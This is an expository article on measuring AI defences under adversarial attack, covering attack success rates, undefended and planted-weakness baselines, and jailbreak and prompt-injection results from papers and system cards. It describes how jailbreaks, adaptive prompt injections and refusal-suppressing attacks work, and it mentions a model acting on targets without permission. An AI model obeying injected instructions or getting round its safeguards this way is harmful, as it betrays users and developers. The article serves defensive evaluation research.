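# Baselines and difficulty calibration in adversarial evaluation of AI defences

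## Why an attack result needs a reference point

Adversarial evaluation tests an AI system by attacking it. Researchers try to make the system fail, for example by altering photographs until a classifier names the wrong object, or by searching for wordings that get a chatbot to answer a request it should refuse. The methods developed around image classifiers in the 2010s. Testers now apply them to language models and to agents (programs in which a language model reads documents, sends messages and takes other actions), and usually call this red teaming. They mostly report the outcome as a single figure, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attacks that count as successful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found an ASR in 66 of them.

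A high attack success rate (ASR) is easy to interpret, because the attacker can produce the inputs that broke the system. A low ASR can mean either that the defence is good or that the attack is bad, and the failed attempts look the same in both cases. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) start from the problem that a weak attack can miss harmful inputs that exist, which makes a vulnerable network look robust.

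Attacks often fail for reasons other than the strength of the defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) warns that very often the only cause is a correctable mistake in how the researcher ran the attack. A defence can also obstruct the attacker's search without removing the weaknesses the attacker is looking for. Many attacks on classifiers follow the gradient, which shows what small change to the input most increases the model's error, and some defences happen to flatten or scramble it. In tests on agents, the malicious message may never arrive, or the run may time out. *GreyZone* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agent applications, does not count such runs as evidence of resistance.

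The evidence so far suggests that a near-zero attack success rate (ASR) can reflect weak attacks rather than a strong defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences for language models. Most of these defences had originally reported near-zero ASRs, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The team chose well-known defences and tuned its attack to each, so the results don't estimate how defences in general would perform. They do show that the near-zero ASRs in those papers were poor evidence of robustness.

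To tell the two readings apart, testers need a second measurement. Suppose an attack succeeds on 2 of 100 requests against a defended chatbot, and testers then run the same attack on the chatbot without its defence. If it succeeds on 3 requests, the defence had almost nothing to stop, and the 2% result is little evidence of how well the defence works. If it succeeds on 90, the attack works on this kind of system and the defence accounts for most of the difference. The undefended chatbot is a baseline defender, meaning a defender of known or presumed weakness that serves as a reference point for others. More generally, as Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a failed attack is evidence of strength only if the attack succeeds more often on weak defenders than on strong ones.

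### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose developers have a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and add a step that cleans noise out of each picture before classification. The tester begins with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues regard the threat model as part of the defence, because without one there may be no experiment that could contradict the claim of robustness. In this example, the attacker wants the classifier to give any wrong label, knows the whole system, including the cleaning step, and may shift each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range. An altered picture that stays within this limit and gets a wrong label is an adversarial example.

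The defender is the whole system under attack, which here means the network and the cleaning step. The attack is a search, typically many small steps along the gradient. Its budget limits both the change to the picture and the computation. According to Carlini and colleagues, at this limit on the change, an attack with full access to the network generally stops improving within 100 or 1,000 steps, while one that can only send inputs and read outputs may need more than 100,000 queries. If a tester stops after ten steps, the attack may fail only because it had too few steps. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. Judging is easy in this case because it only requires comparing the network's label with the correct one.

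Suppose the classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test pictures correctly, and still labels 500 of those correctly under attack. Its robust accuracy, the share of all inputs it labels correctly under attack, is 50%. Papers differ on how they calculate the attack success rate (ASR). It is 400 out of 900, or 44%, if only pictures that the classifier originally labelled correctly count as targets, and 500 out of 1,000, or 50%, if every wrong label counts.

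Even in so clean a case the measurement errs in one direction. Carlini and colleagues write a common definition of the quantity that testers are after as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

where $x$ is a picture with correct label $y$, $f$ is the classifier, $L$ measures its error, $D$ is the distance between the original picture and the altered one, and $\epsilon$ is the limit on that distance. The maximum runs over every permitted alteration, and nobody can usually compute it exactly. An attack returns the worst alteration that it happened to find, which is at most as bad as the true worst. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the real one. A good attack gives a tight bound and a bad attack a loose one, and the number itself does not show which.

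A language-model evaluation has the same parts, but more of them are open to argument. Wan and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, with the 520 harmful requests of AdvBench, a widely reused list. The attacker wants the model to comply with requests that it should refuse, and has full access because anyone can download the model. The defender is the model alone, without filters, but its training already makes it refuse many of them. The attack is GCG, an automated search for a string of text to add to the request. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, for a string of 20 tokens (word fragments). A human annotator read the responses and counted 5.0% of them as successes.

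Whether 5.0% is the right number depends on the judge. Eight automatic judges went over the same 520 responses, and their ASRs ran from 1.9% to 7.7%. For Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a judge is a stand-in for the success criterion that researchers actually care about, much as the list of requests is a stand-in for everything an attacker might ask. In their notation $L$ is the system, $P_i$ is one of $n$ requests, $\tau$ is the change that the attack makes to it, and $J$ is a judge that returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With one attempt per request,

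$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau(P_i));\,P_i\big)$$

The ASR can change when the system $L$, the attack, the judge or the list of requests changes, but only a change in $L$ is a change in the defender. The ASR also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and whether it counts attempts or requests. If an attacker makes ten independent attempts at each request, each with a 5% chance of success, the ASR is 5% per attempt but about 40% per request, so readers need to know which was counted to interpret it.

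Llama-3 is less robust than the 5.0% alone suggests. Wan and colleagues also used an attack that works inside the model and suppresses the internal signal that goes with refusal. Its ASR was 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG's, depending on which of the eight automatic judges scored it. A person who has downloaded the model can mount either attack. For that attacker, the low figure reflected the weakness of GCG, which a tester who had only GCG could not have known.

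### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and attacks that adapt

GCG is one way of producing jailbreaks, which are inputs a user gives a model to make it comply with a request it should refuse. The user is the attacker, and the attack harms the developer or the public. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. An attacker hides instructions in material the model reads to divert it from the user's task. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page that contains an instruction to forward the user's files. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this indirect prompt injection in its glossary and attributes the weakness to combining untrusted text with a prompt from a more trusted party.

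To judge a jailbreak, the judge usually reads the model's answer, but for an injection it has to establish what the agent did. *GreyZone* notes that an agent's statement that it has disclosed private data does not prove a leak; there must be evidence that protected information reached someone with no right to it.

Both kinds of attack come in static and adaptive forms. A static attack is a fixed set of inputs, written without regard to the defence under test. Many of these sets consist of published prompts that once worked on an earlier model, so stopping them shows that a defence can handle known attacks. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker adjusts to the defence, and it can succeed far more often. Nasr and colleagues tested two simple defences against prompt injection, one that marks off part of the text with delimiters and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted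 material. Static attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.

Other comparisons give a smaller gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports results for several defences on the small model Qwen3-4B. The highest attack success rate against each defence averages 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The adaptive runs covered only 40 cases from a vulnerable subset, while the static runs covered 420, so part of the difference may come from the choice of cases.

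Scores also depend on the attacker in systems other than chatbots. *CAGE 4* is a simulated computer network on which researchers train automatic defenders, and its scores become more negative as damage increases. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) reports that the same trained defender scored −136 against the simulator's standard attacker and −843 against another. Such a score describes a particular pairing of attacker and defender, and a baseline helps by keeping one of them fixed while the other changes.

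### Kinds of baseline defender

| Baseline defender | What it is | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | The same model without the defence under test | Does the attack work on this model, and how much does the defence take away? |
| Defender with a planted weakness | A system with a flaw that the testers put there on purpose | Can the attack find a flaw that certainly exists? |
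| Simple defence | A cheap measure, such as a reminder in the prompt | Does the new defence do better than something that costs almost nothing? |
| Defender that refuses everything | A chatbot that declines every request, or a classifier that never commits itself | How much of a good security score comes from being useless? |
| Earlier or rival model | Another system under the same kind of attack | Has protection improved, and by how much? |
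| Graded series of defenders | Several defenders in order from weak to strong | Over what range can the attack tell defenders apart? |

A reference target is certain to be weak only if the weakness was planted. Zimmermann and colleagues alter a classifier so that an adversarial example must exist within the attacker's limit, which means that failure to find one shows a flaw in the attack. Other kinds of reference target are only presumed to be weak, and the presumption can be wrong. Llama-3, for example, had no added defence but still resisted GCG on about 95% of requests.

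A defender that refuses everything is a useful baseline because it shows that a system can resist every attack and still be useless. A classifier that answers "cat" to every CIFAR-10 picture is right 10% of the time, and no attack can change its answers. A chatbot that declines all requests has an attack success rate of zero. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for accuracy on ordinary inputs next to every robustness figure and, where a defence rejects suspicious inputs, for a curve that shows how much ordinary accuracy it loses at each rejection threshold.

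Graded series are rarer. *ACEA* (2026), a platform that sets attacking and defending language models against each other, comes close. One attacker faces four defences for thirty rounds on each target, and the defences run on either a large model or one roughly forty times smaller. The series is ordered by model size, and it is only a guess that the larger model defends better. A single defence can also provide a series if it has a setting that can be varied gradually. For defences that rely on randomness, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random choice, making sure that the attack then succeeds, and gradually restoring the randomness to see whether the success rate starts to fall.

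### What testers use them for

Testers need to check the attack before anything else. If it fails against a defender it should beat, their method is faulty, and the attack's failure against the real defence is no longer good evidence that the defence works. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend trying the attack on a similar but undefended model.

Researchers can also use the undefended model to measure how much a defence contributes. A protected chatbot may refuse a request because of the new defence or because the model would have refused it anyway, and only a comparison with the undefended model separates the two. For example, GCG succeeds against undefended Llama-3 about 5% of the time, so a defence that cut this rate to zero would have removed only about five percentage points.

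A baseline can also set a minimum standard. A new defence that costs money, slows the system down or blocks legitimate users should at least beat a sentence or two of extra instructions under the same attack. But the attack has to be strong. The two simple defences that Nasr and colleagues tried looked nearly perfect against static attacks, so even a much better defence could hardly have scored higher on that test.

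The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has found universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across a range of malicious requests, in every system it has tested. Recording only whether each system was broken would not distinguish between them, so testers can measure the effort required instead. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one and over 7 hours to break the other. The 7-hour figure would be hard to interpret without the 10-minute one. The comparison covers only two systems and one of the best-defended subjects, and AISI describes progress elsewhere as much more limited.

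Researchers who rank attacks use defenders to measure them. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a new jailbreak method with an attack success rate (ASR) of 65% and an older one with 40% on the same system. The new method succeeded more often in this trial, but calling it the better method is an inference to other requests and systems, and the choice of defender can determine that conclusion. Against a very weak defender both methods succeed nearly every time (a ceiling effect), and against a very strong one both nearly always fail (a floor effect). In either case the success rates don't show which method is better, even if one is far better against defenders of intermediate strength.

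## Undefended models: does the attack work, and what does the defence add?

The undefended model serves as a positive control in adversarial evaluation. A laboratory that tests blood for a virus also tests a sample known to contain it. If that sample comes back negative, something is wrong with the test, and the patients' negative results can't be trusted. Similarly, if the attack fails on the undefended model, testers need a better attack or a weaker model.

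A defence for a classifier usually consists of several changes, some meant to protect it and others added to repair side effects. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to remove only the protective parts and attack what is left. Suppose the designers of a noise-cleaning step also round the pixel values, which leaves the attacker without a usable gradient. A gradient attack then beats the bare classifier but fails against the full defence, and the testers credit the cleaning step. If they also attack the classifier with only the rounding in place, the attack fails there too, and they can see that the rounding was blocking it.

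### Sanity tests

One success on an undefended model shows that the attack can work. Carlini and colleagues add several checks on how the success rate should vary with conditions, and they recommend plotting it against the size of the permitted change.

The attack success rate (ASR) should rise as the limit on changes to the input rises. A larger limit permits every change that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack can never do worse under it. If the measured ASR falls, the attack has missed adversarial examples that the smaller limit allowed, perhaps because its steps grew with the limit and overshoot. But an attack can pass this check and still be weak, for example if its ASR rises steadily from only 1% to 3%.

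If the limit on pixel changes is very large, accuracy has to collapse. When pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may move each by 0.5, every picture can become the same uniform grey. The classifier must give identical pictures identical labels, so with ten equally common classes it is right at most 10% of the time, whatever the defence. A higher measured accuracy proves that the attack is failing. With no limit at all, the attacker can swap the picture for one from another class, and success should reach 100%. In practice accuracy often collapses at smaller limits. According to Carlini and colleagues, a change of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognisable to people, whereas people can often still read MNIST's handwritten digits at 0.3.

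This check catches attacks that are completely broken, but it does not show whether an attack works when only small changes are allowed. An attack that only fades images towards grey would pass, yet it would find very few adversarial examples at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

Other checks compare two attacks, one of which can do everything the other can. An attack that takes many small steps should beat one that takes a single step, and an attack with full access to the network should beat one that uses only its outputs. When the weaker attack wins, the defence is probably obscuring the gradient. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks image by image, because averages can conceal cases where only the weaker attack succeeded. They also suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on about a hundred images, in case this finds something the attacks missed. These comparisons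 are uninformative when both attacks fail, each for a different reason. For example, defences that use randomness can disrupt gradient attacks and also defeat current gradient-free attacks.

Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient. They expect some useless defences would satisfy every item, and note that some of the strongest defences known in 2019 did not.

For language models, the budget is often a number of attempts. More attempts cannot lower the share of requests that the attacker breaks at least once, so attack success rises with the budget here too. VentureBeat cites a test from the system card (the developer's report on model testing) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on and no safeguards. A single prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th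 attempt.

The collapse at a large budget does not carry over to language models, because no number of attempts guarantees that a language model will comply. In a constrained coding environment, the same attack failed 200 times out of 200, again without safeguards. The model may be robust there, or the attack may suit graphical interfaces better than code. Either way, the positive control failed, so testers could not use this attack to measure what safeguards add in that environment.

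### Setting the budget on an undefended classifier

Testers can also use an undefended model to decide how large a budget to allow. In *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 without any defence and searched for the smallest budget at which its accuracy under attack fell below 1%. They tested six kinds of change, three that alter pixel values and three that shift the position of pixels. When every pixel value could change by up to the same amount, the smallest budget was 0.024 of the full range, or about 6/255.

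With the limit set this way, the undefended classifier scores practically zero, so almost all the accuracy that a defended classifier keeps is due to its defence. Different kinds of change also become comparable, since each limit is just large enough to defeat the same undefended classifier. However, the limit depends on the attack used to set it. A weaker attack needs a larger change to do the same damage, so the limit would be too high for every defence tested.

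Xia and colleagues tested five versions of adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples. Against a standard gradient attack at the 0.024 limit, the five kept between 61.7% and 63.0% accuracy, so the defence added more than 60 percentage points.

That estimate is somewhat too high. Xia and colleagues repeated the attack with 22 different measures of the classifier's error, added adversarial examples transferred from other models, and counted a picture as safe only if every attack on it failed. Accuracy fell to between 55.8% and 57.8%. The standard attack had overstated the robustness of the defended classifiers by 5 to 6 points, even though the limit was large enough to break the undefended one.

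They trace part of the gap to what they call gradient traps. An attack might push a classifier's confidence in the correct label down from 90% to 20%, while the other nine labels share the remainder at about 9% each. The usual measure of error has risen from 0.1 to 1.6, so the search appears to be going well, but the classifier still chooses the correct label. Xia and colleagues saw this pattern in the failed attempts where the error had risen most. An attack's success on the undefended classifier does not show whether this problem will occur.

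When they also allowed changes whose total over all pixels was limited, accuracy dropped to between 0.7% and 3.6%. This fall is much larger because it comes from a broader threat model, in which the attacker may choose between two kinds of change for each picture. It is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the first attack.

### Two ways to count what a defence removes

Once the attack has passed the control, the same two runs give the contribution of the defence. If $A_0$ is the ASR against the undefended model and $A_1$ the ASR against the defended one,

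$$\text{absolute reduction} = A_0 - A_1, \qquad \text{retained success} = \frac{A_1}{A_0}$$

If a defence cuts one attack's success rate from 90% to 9% and another's from 20% to 2%, both rates fall to a tenth of their original value, but the first falls by 81 percentage points and the second by only 18.

Retained success describes the defence as a filter that still lets through one in ten of the attacks that would have succeeded without it. This assumes that any attack that beats the defended model would also have beaten the undefended one, which is reasonable for a filter that only blocks, but less so for a defence that rewrites requests or retrains the model. The absolute reduction is the number of attacks stopped per hundred sent, and it can never exceed $A_0$.

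Retained success is the better measure for comparing results across models or attacks with different values of $A_0$, but it becomes unreliable when $A_0$ is low. With 100 requests in each run, one more success against the defended model raises retained success from 2/20 (10%) to 3/20 (15%). In the case with the higher $A_0$, one more success raises it only from 10% to 11%.

Anthropic's published figures for its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, allow both calculations. The adaptive attacker combined prompt injection techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The rates are shares of attempts, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

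| Model | Model alone | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards | Reduction from improved safeguards | Retained success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% | 11.8 points | 14.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% | 11.9 points | 13.8% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 9.6 points | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 6.6 points | 17.5% |

Opus 4.5 has the lowest rate with the safeguards on, although they removed fewer points from it than from any other model. Much of its advantage existed before they were switched on. The old safeguards did even less, lowering the rate for Opus 4.5 by 0.4 points, a difference that chance alone could produce with 2,200 to 3,200 attempts per figure. A reader who saw only the 7.6% might have credited it to a decent defence.

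Retained success also changes with the budget. Suppose each attempt succeeds 20% of the time without the defence and 2% with it, and that attempts are independent. After $k$ attempts at the same request, retained success is

$$\frac{1-(1-0.02)^k}{1-(1-0.20)^k}$$

The attacker retains 10% of its undefended success with one attempt, about 20% with ten and 87% with a hundred. The share rises even though the defence stays the same, because a patient attacker eventually gets through with or without it. In the graphical-interface test of Opus 4.6, safeguards lowered the success rate by the 200th attempt from 78.6% to 57.1%, so the attacker retained 73% of its success. Real attempts are not independent. If they were, 200 attempts at 17.8% each would almost never all fail, yet about a fifth of the cases held out without safeguards. Some tasks evidently resist this attacker however often it tries.

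### Refusals that the defence did not cause

*ACEA* (September 2026) separates the effect of a defence from the target model's own refusals within a single run. When the defence blocks an attack, the platform still has the target generate an answer, and an LLM judge scores that answer, which the attacker never sees. The platform records each round as one of four outcomes: the defence refused the request, the defence altered the reply, the target refused on its own, or the attack succeeded.

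*ACEA* uses these records to compute a defence rate, the share of rounds in which the attacker obtained nothing, and an attributed defence rate, which counts only the rounds that the defence blocked or filtered. In one run of thirty rounds, a deliberately minimal defence had a defence rate of 1.000 and an attributed rate of 0.000, because the target refused all thirty attacks and the defence blocked none. A second run against a different target gave the same result. A defence from an outside developer blocked all six attacks it faced and scored 1.000 on both measures.

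The attributed rate can still overstate a defence's effect, because it counts blocked attacks that the target would have refused anyway. Suppose 20 of 100 attacks would succeed against the target alone, and the defence blocks 60 of the 100, including 18 of those 20. Its defence rate is 98% and its attributed rate is 60%, but it has lowered the ASR by 18 points, from 20% to 2%. Calculating that reduction requires the target's undelivered answers, which *ACEA* also uses in a further score for the harm that the defence removed. The method fails when a defence rewrites the request, because the target then answers the new version and its answer to the original remains unknown.

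In a separate comparison, *ACEA* tested the same attacker and the same weak defence, a single yes-or-no question to a small model, with two different targets. The attacker had no successes in thirty rounds when the target was Gemini 2.5 Pro and 21 when it was the small model Ministral 3B. *ACEA* concludes that measuring a defence requires a permissive target. Telling GPT-4o, a more resistant target, to be as indulgent as possible did not make it permissive. The ASR was 10% with those instructions and averaged 13% without them. Testers may have to change the model itself to get a usable undefended model.

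These are small experiments. Three runs of the weak defence against GPT-4o gave success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%, and most other pairings ran only once. The researchers work for AIFT, a company in Singapore, and they built the platform, the attacker and the two main defences. They also had to work out afterwards, from request logs, which model was which target. The thirty-round result shows that the two rates can be completely different, but not how often this happens in practice.

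### The references that developers choose

Developers can get round unaided refusals with a helpful-only model, one that they have trained to be useful but not to decline harmful requests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used such a model to test Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks. The defence consists of one classifier that screens requests and another that watches the answer as the model writes it. People in a bug-bounty programme had attacked a prototype, and the researchers replayed a tenth of their prompts against five configurations, four of which form a sequence:

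- helpful-only model: about 16% of prompts succeeded
- ordinary model, with its training to refuse: about 14%
- the same model with the input classifier: 2%
- the same model with both classifiers: 0.5%

The other figures would be hard to interpret without the one for the helpful-only model, because most of these prompts failed even on a model that had no training to refuse. Sharma and colleagues suspect that participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. Training to refuse removed 2 of the 16 points available, and the classifiers removed 13.5. How much each classifier contributed is less certain. The output classifier accounts for only 1.5 points, but it checked only what the input classifier had let through and might have stopped far more on its own.

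For an automated test, Sharma and colleagues wrote attacks for ten questions about chemical weapons and, as a positive control, discarded every prompt that failed on a helpful-only model. The remaining attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the ordinary Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and an improved pair of classifiers cut this to under 5%. The reduction is more than 81 points, six times the 13.5 points in the replay, but retained success is similar, at under 6% in this test and about 4% in the replay. The classifiers, questions and grading also differed between the tests, but much of the sixfold gap comes from how the researchers assembled the two sets of attacks. Discarding failed prompts raises $A_0$ and therefore the largest reduction that can be measured.

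Once a defence is in service, its developer may care more about how a replacement compares with it than with no defence at all. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the earlier type of classifier system as its baseline. It counts high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that get useful answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. An answer is useful if it scores at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards, so the definition of success still depends on an undefended model. Human attackers made 695,000 queries to the older type of system and found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities. They found one in the new production system, after 198,000 queries. The rate fell from 0.019 to 0.005 per thousand queries.

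The direction is encouraging, but the counts are low. At the old rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues faced the same problem with an intermediate version of the system, and argued that the classifiers matter much more than the model behind them. The replay by Sharma and colleagues supports this, since refusal training removed only 2 of the 16 points, but the replay covered only one model and one set of prompts.

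Cunningham and colleagues also used an unguarded model to measure how much attacks reduce the quality of its answers. Claude Opus 4 normally answers 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science problems. Under two attacks that disguise both the request and the answer, its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49%. A defence that leaves attackers with only such methods has lowered the quality of the answers they get, but an ASR that counts any compliant answer would not reflect this.

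The clearest baseline for an added safeguard is the same model under the same attack with the safeguard off. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 makes this kind of comparison, and reports that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions from Anthropic's own chat service than without them. For browser attacks on the preceding model, Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports from the May 2026 system card that 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them, when the model was set to reason before acting. The safeguards therefore left less than 2% of the original success rate. The 31.5% also helps show how difficult the test was. Anthropic's earlier browser test gave a success rate of only 8.0% for the older Opus 4.5, so unless Opus 4.8 is much easier to hijack, the newer test is harder, and the 0.5% is a better result than it would have been against the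 earlier attacks.

When the protection comes from training, developers cannot switch it off to measure its effect, so they often compare the model with its predecessor. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its jailbreak tests on hacking, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. New training for robustness probably accounts for part of the difference, but the two models differ in many other ways, and the figures don't show how much each change contributed. The choice of attacks can also favour the newer model. OpenAI checks Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, which is a sensible way to make sure that old vulnerabilities stay fixed. But comparing the two models on these attacks would favour Astra, because the attacks were chosen for having worked before and developers have had time to train against them.

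A previous model is a poor baseline if it was tested with different safeguards. In a test with no attacker, OpenAI also measured how often a model given a difficult or impossible task acts on targets without permission. Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI specifies that Sol ran without production safeguards. If Astra ran with them, the 48-point difference would reflect both the safeguards and the improvement in the model.

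Outside testers can at least run the same attacks on both models. In a prompt injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In Anthropic's own browser test, the rate for Opus 5 was 0% across 129 scenarios, so no later model can score better on that test.

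Customers choosing between products will naturally compare rival models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an earlier Gray Swan benchmark in which strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time within 100. Rates for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 went as high as 92%. These figures help to rank the products, but they don't separate the effect of added safeguards from that of the underlying models. Customers can't build such a ranking from the developers' own reports, because the developers report different measures. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives a robustness score, where higher is better, for known attacks on one type of connection to outside services, while Anthropic gives success rates for adaptive attacks on several types.

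## Defenders with a planted weakness

An undefended model is an imperfect check on an attack's strength. It may resist the attack even without a defence, as Llama-3 mostly resisted GCG. Even if the attack beats the undefended model, it may fail against the defended one because part of the defence obstructs the search. Testers can avoid both problems by keeping the defence and deliberately adding a flaw to it. A successful attack then certainly exists, so an attack method that fails to find one must be too weak.

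Zimmermann and colleagues compare a claim of robustness to a theorem and the evaluation behind it to a proof. A reader can reject a proof by pointing to one faulty line, without showing that the theorem is false. Similarly, a reader can reject an evaluation whose attack misses a planted flaw, even though the defence may still be good.

### The binarization test

Zimmermann and colleagues call their method the binarization test because it turns a classifier with many labels into one with two. Most image classifiers consist of a feature extractor, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a readout, the final layer, which uses those numbers to choose a label. The test replaces the readout and keeps the feature extractor, so that the new classifier behaves as much as possible like the original. For each test picture $x_c$, with a limit $\epsilon$ on the attacker's change, testers take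 these steps:

1. They draw many inner points, which are random alterations of the picture that stay a little inside the limit, and add the picture itself.
2. They draw one or more boundary points, which are alterations of exactly the permitted size.
3. They run all these points through the feature extractor $f^*$ and train a new readout $g$ to give inner points the label 0 and boundary points the label 1.
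4. They check that $g$ labels every one of these points correctly, and skip the picture if it does not.
5. They run the original attack, with its original settings, on the new classifier $h(x) = g(f^*(x))$, starting from $x_c$.

If $x_b$ is a boundary point, then

$$h(x_c)=0,\qquad h(x_b)=1,\qquad D(x_c,x_b)=\epsilon$$

The boundary point lies within the attacker's limit and has a different label from the original picture, so it is an adversarial example. The new classifier only separates this heavily altered version of the picture from less altered ones, and no longer recognises what the picture shows. The attack has to find that version or any other with the label 1. The test score is the share of pictures on which it succeeds.

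Some weak attacks fail only because a classifier's outputs are very large or very small. To reproduce that failure in the test, Zimmermann and colleagues rescaled the new readout so that its outputs covered the same range as the old one's. They used 512 CIFAR-10 images and, for most defences, 999 inner points and one boundary point per image. The whole study took about 2,500 GPU hours.

### Defences that reject suspicious inputs

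Some defences add a detector, an extra program that rejects pictures that look tampered with. An attack then has to both change the classifier's label and get past the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues leave the detector unchanged and run two tests.

In the regular test, testers redraw the boundary points until the detector accepts them, so the planted example changes the label without triggering a rejection. Some attacks on detectors imitate a genuine picture from another class. For these, testers also supply pictures with the label 1 that the detector accepts, at 1.75 times the permitted distance.

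An attack that ignores the detector could still pass the regular test, because the detector was tuned for a different classification problem and may reject almost nothing in the new one. The inverted test therefore reverses the detector's verdicts. Testers plant a boundary point that the detector rejects, and the attack succeeds only if it changes the label and triggers a rejection. An attack that ignores the detector is unlikely to pass both tests, and a reliable evaluation has to pass both.

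### What the test found

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, three of them with detectors, and set the pass mark at 0.95. Eleven evaluations failed. Stronger attacks substantially lowered the robust accuracy of all 13 defences, so the two evaluations that passed had also overstated robustness. Because the sample included no sound evaluation of a good defence, the results can't show how often the test would reject one.

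Two of the defences were still unbroken. For the first, the original attack scored 0.04, finding an adversarial example for only about 20 of the 512 pictures. The score was low because of an error in the evaluation code. The classifier had layers that rescale their inputs using running statistics, and the code let these statistics change during the attack, which altered the classifier's behaviour. Zimmermann and colleagues froze the statistics and raised the number of gradient steps from 20 to 75. The repaired attack scored 1.0, and against the real defence it cut robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

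The second defence used a detector, which the original attack ignored. That attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. A new attack designed to fool the classifier and the detector together scored 0.99, and robust accuracy fell from 99% to below 12%.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) used the test on a newer defence, which adds noise to a picture at several resolutions and combines the predictions of several layers of the network. Against AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks, the defence kept a robust accuracy of 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. It had also done well on a common sanity test, in which its designers attacked it with no limit on the change to the picture. The resulting pictures had features of the target class, which suggested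 that the gradient was a usable guide for attacks.

The original evaluation found the planted examples only 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues then built a stronger attack. They attacked a version of the defence that lacked its unusual method of combining verdicts, averaged over the random noise, and used the resulting examples against the full defence. After further adjustments, the attack reduced robust accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. The unlimited attack had shown only that the gradient was useful for large changes, whereas the planted examples used changes small enough that the defence was supposed to withstand them.

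### How hard the test should be

A planted flaw can be so easy to find that any attack succeeds. To check for this, Zimmermann and colleagues also run an attack that only guesses. It tries about as many random alterations within the limit as the real attack makes queries, and it succeeds on a picture if at least one alteration gets the label 1. The random-attack success rate is the share of pictures on which it succeeds. They drew 200 alterations from the interior of the permitted region and 200 from its corners, where every pixel value changes by the full amount. They had placed the planted examples in the corners, so sampling there made the random attack stronger and measured the test's difficulty more realistically.

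The random-attack success rate rises quickly with the number of guesses, even if few guesses succeed. If all pictures were equally easy to attack, a rate of 75% with 400 guesses would mean that only about 0.35% of guesses hit an adversarial example.

Testers can adjust the difficulty with several settings:

| Setting | Effect on the test |
|---|---|
| More inner points | Harder, because the readout learns to give the label 0 to more of the region |
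| More boundary points | Easier, because there are more planted examples to find |
| Dividing line closer to the boundary point | Harder, because fewer alterations get the label 1 |
| Boundary points in the corners of the region | Harder |

The third setting exists because many readouts separate the training points perfectly but place the line between the two labels in different positions. Zimmermann and colleagues put it 99.9% of the way from the nearest inner point to the boundary point.

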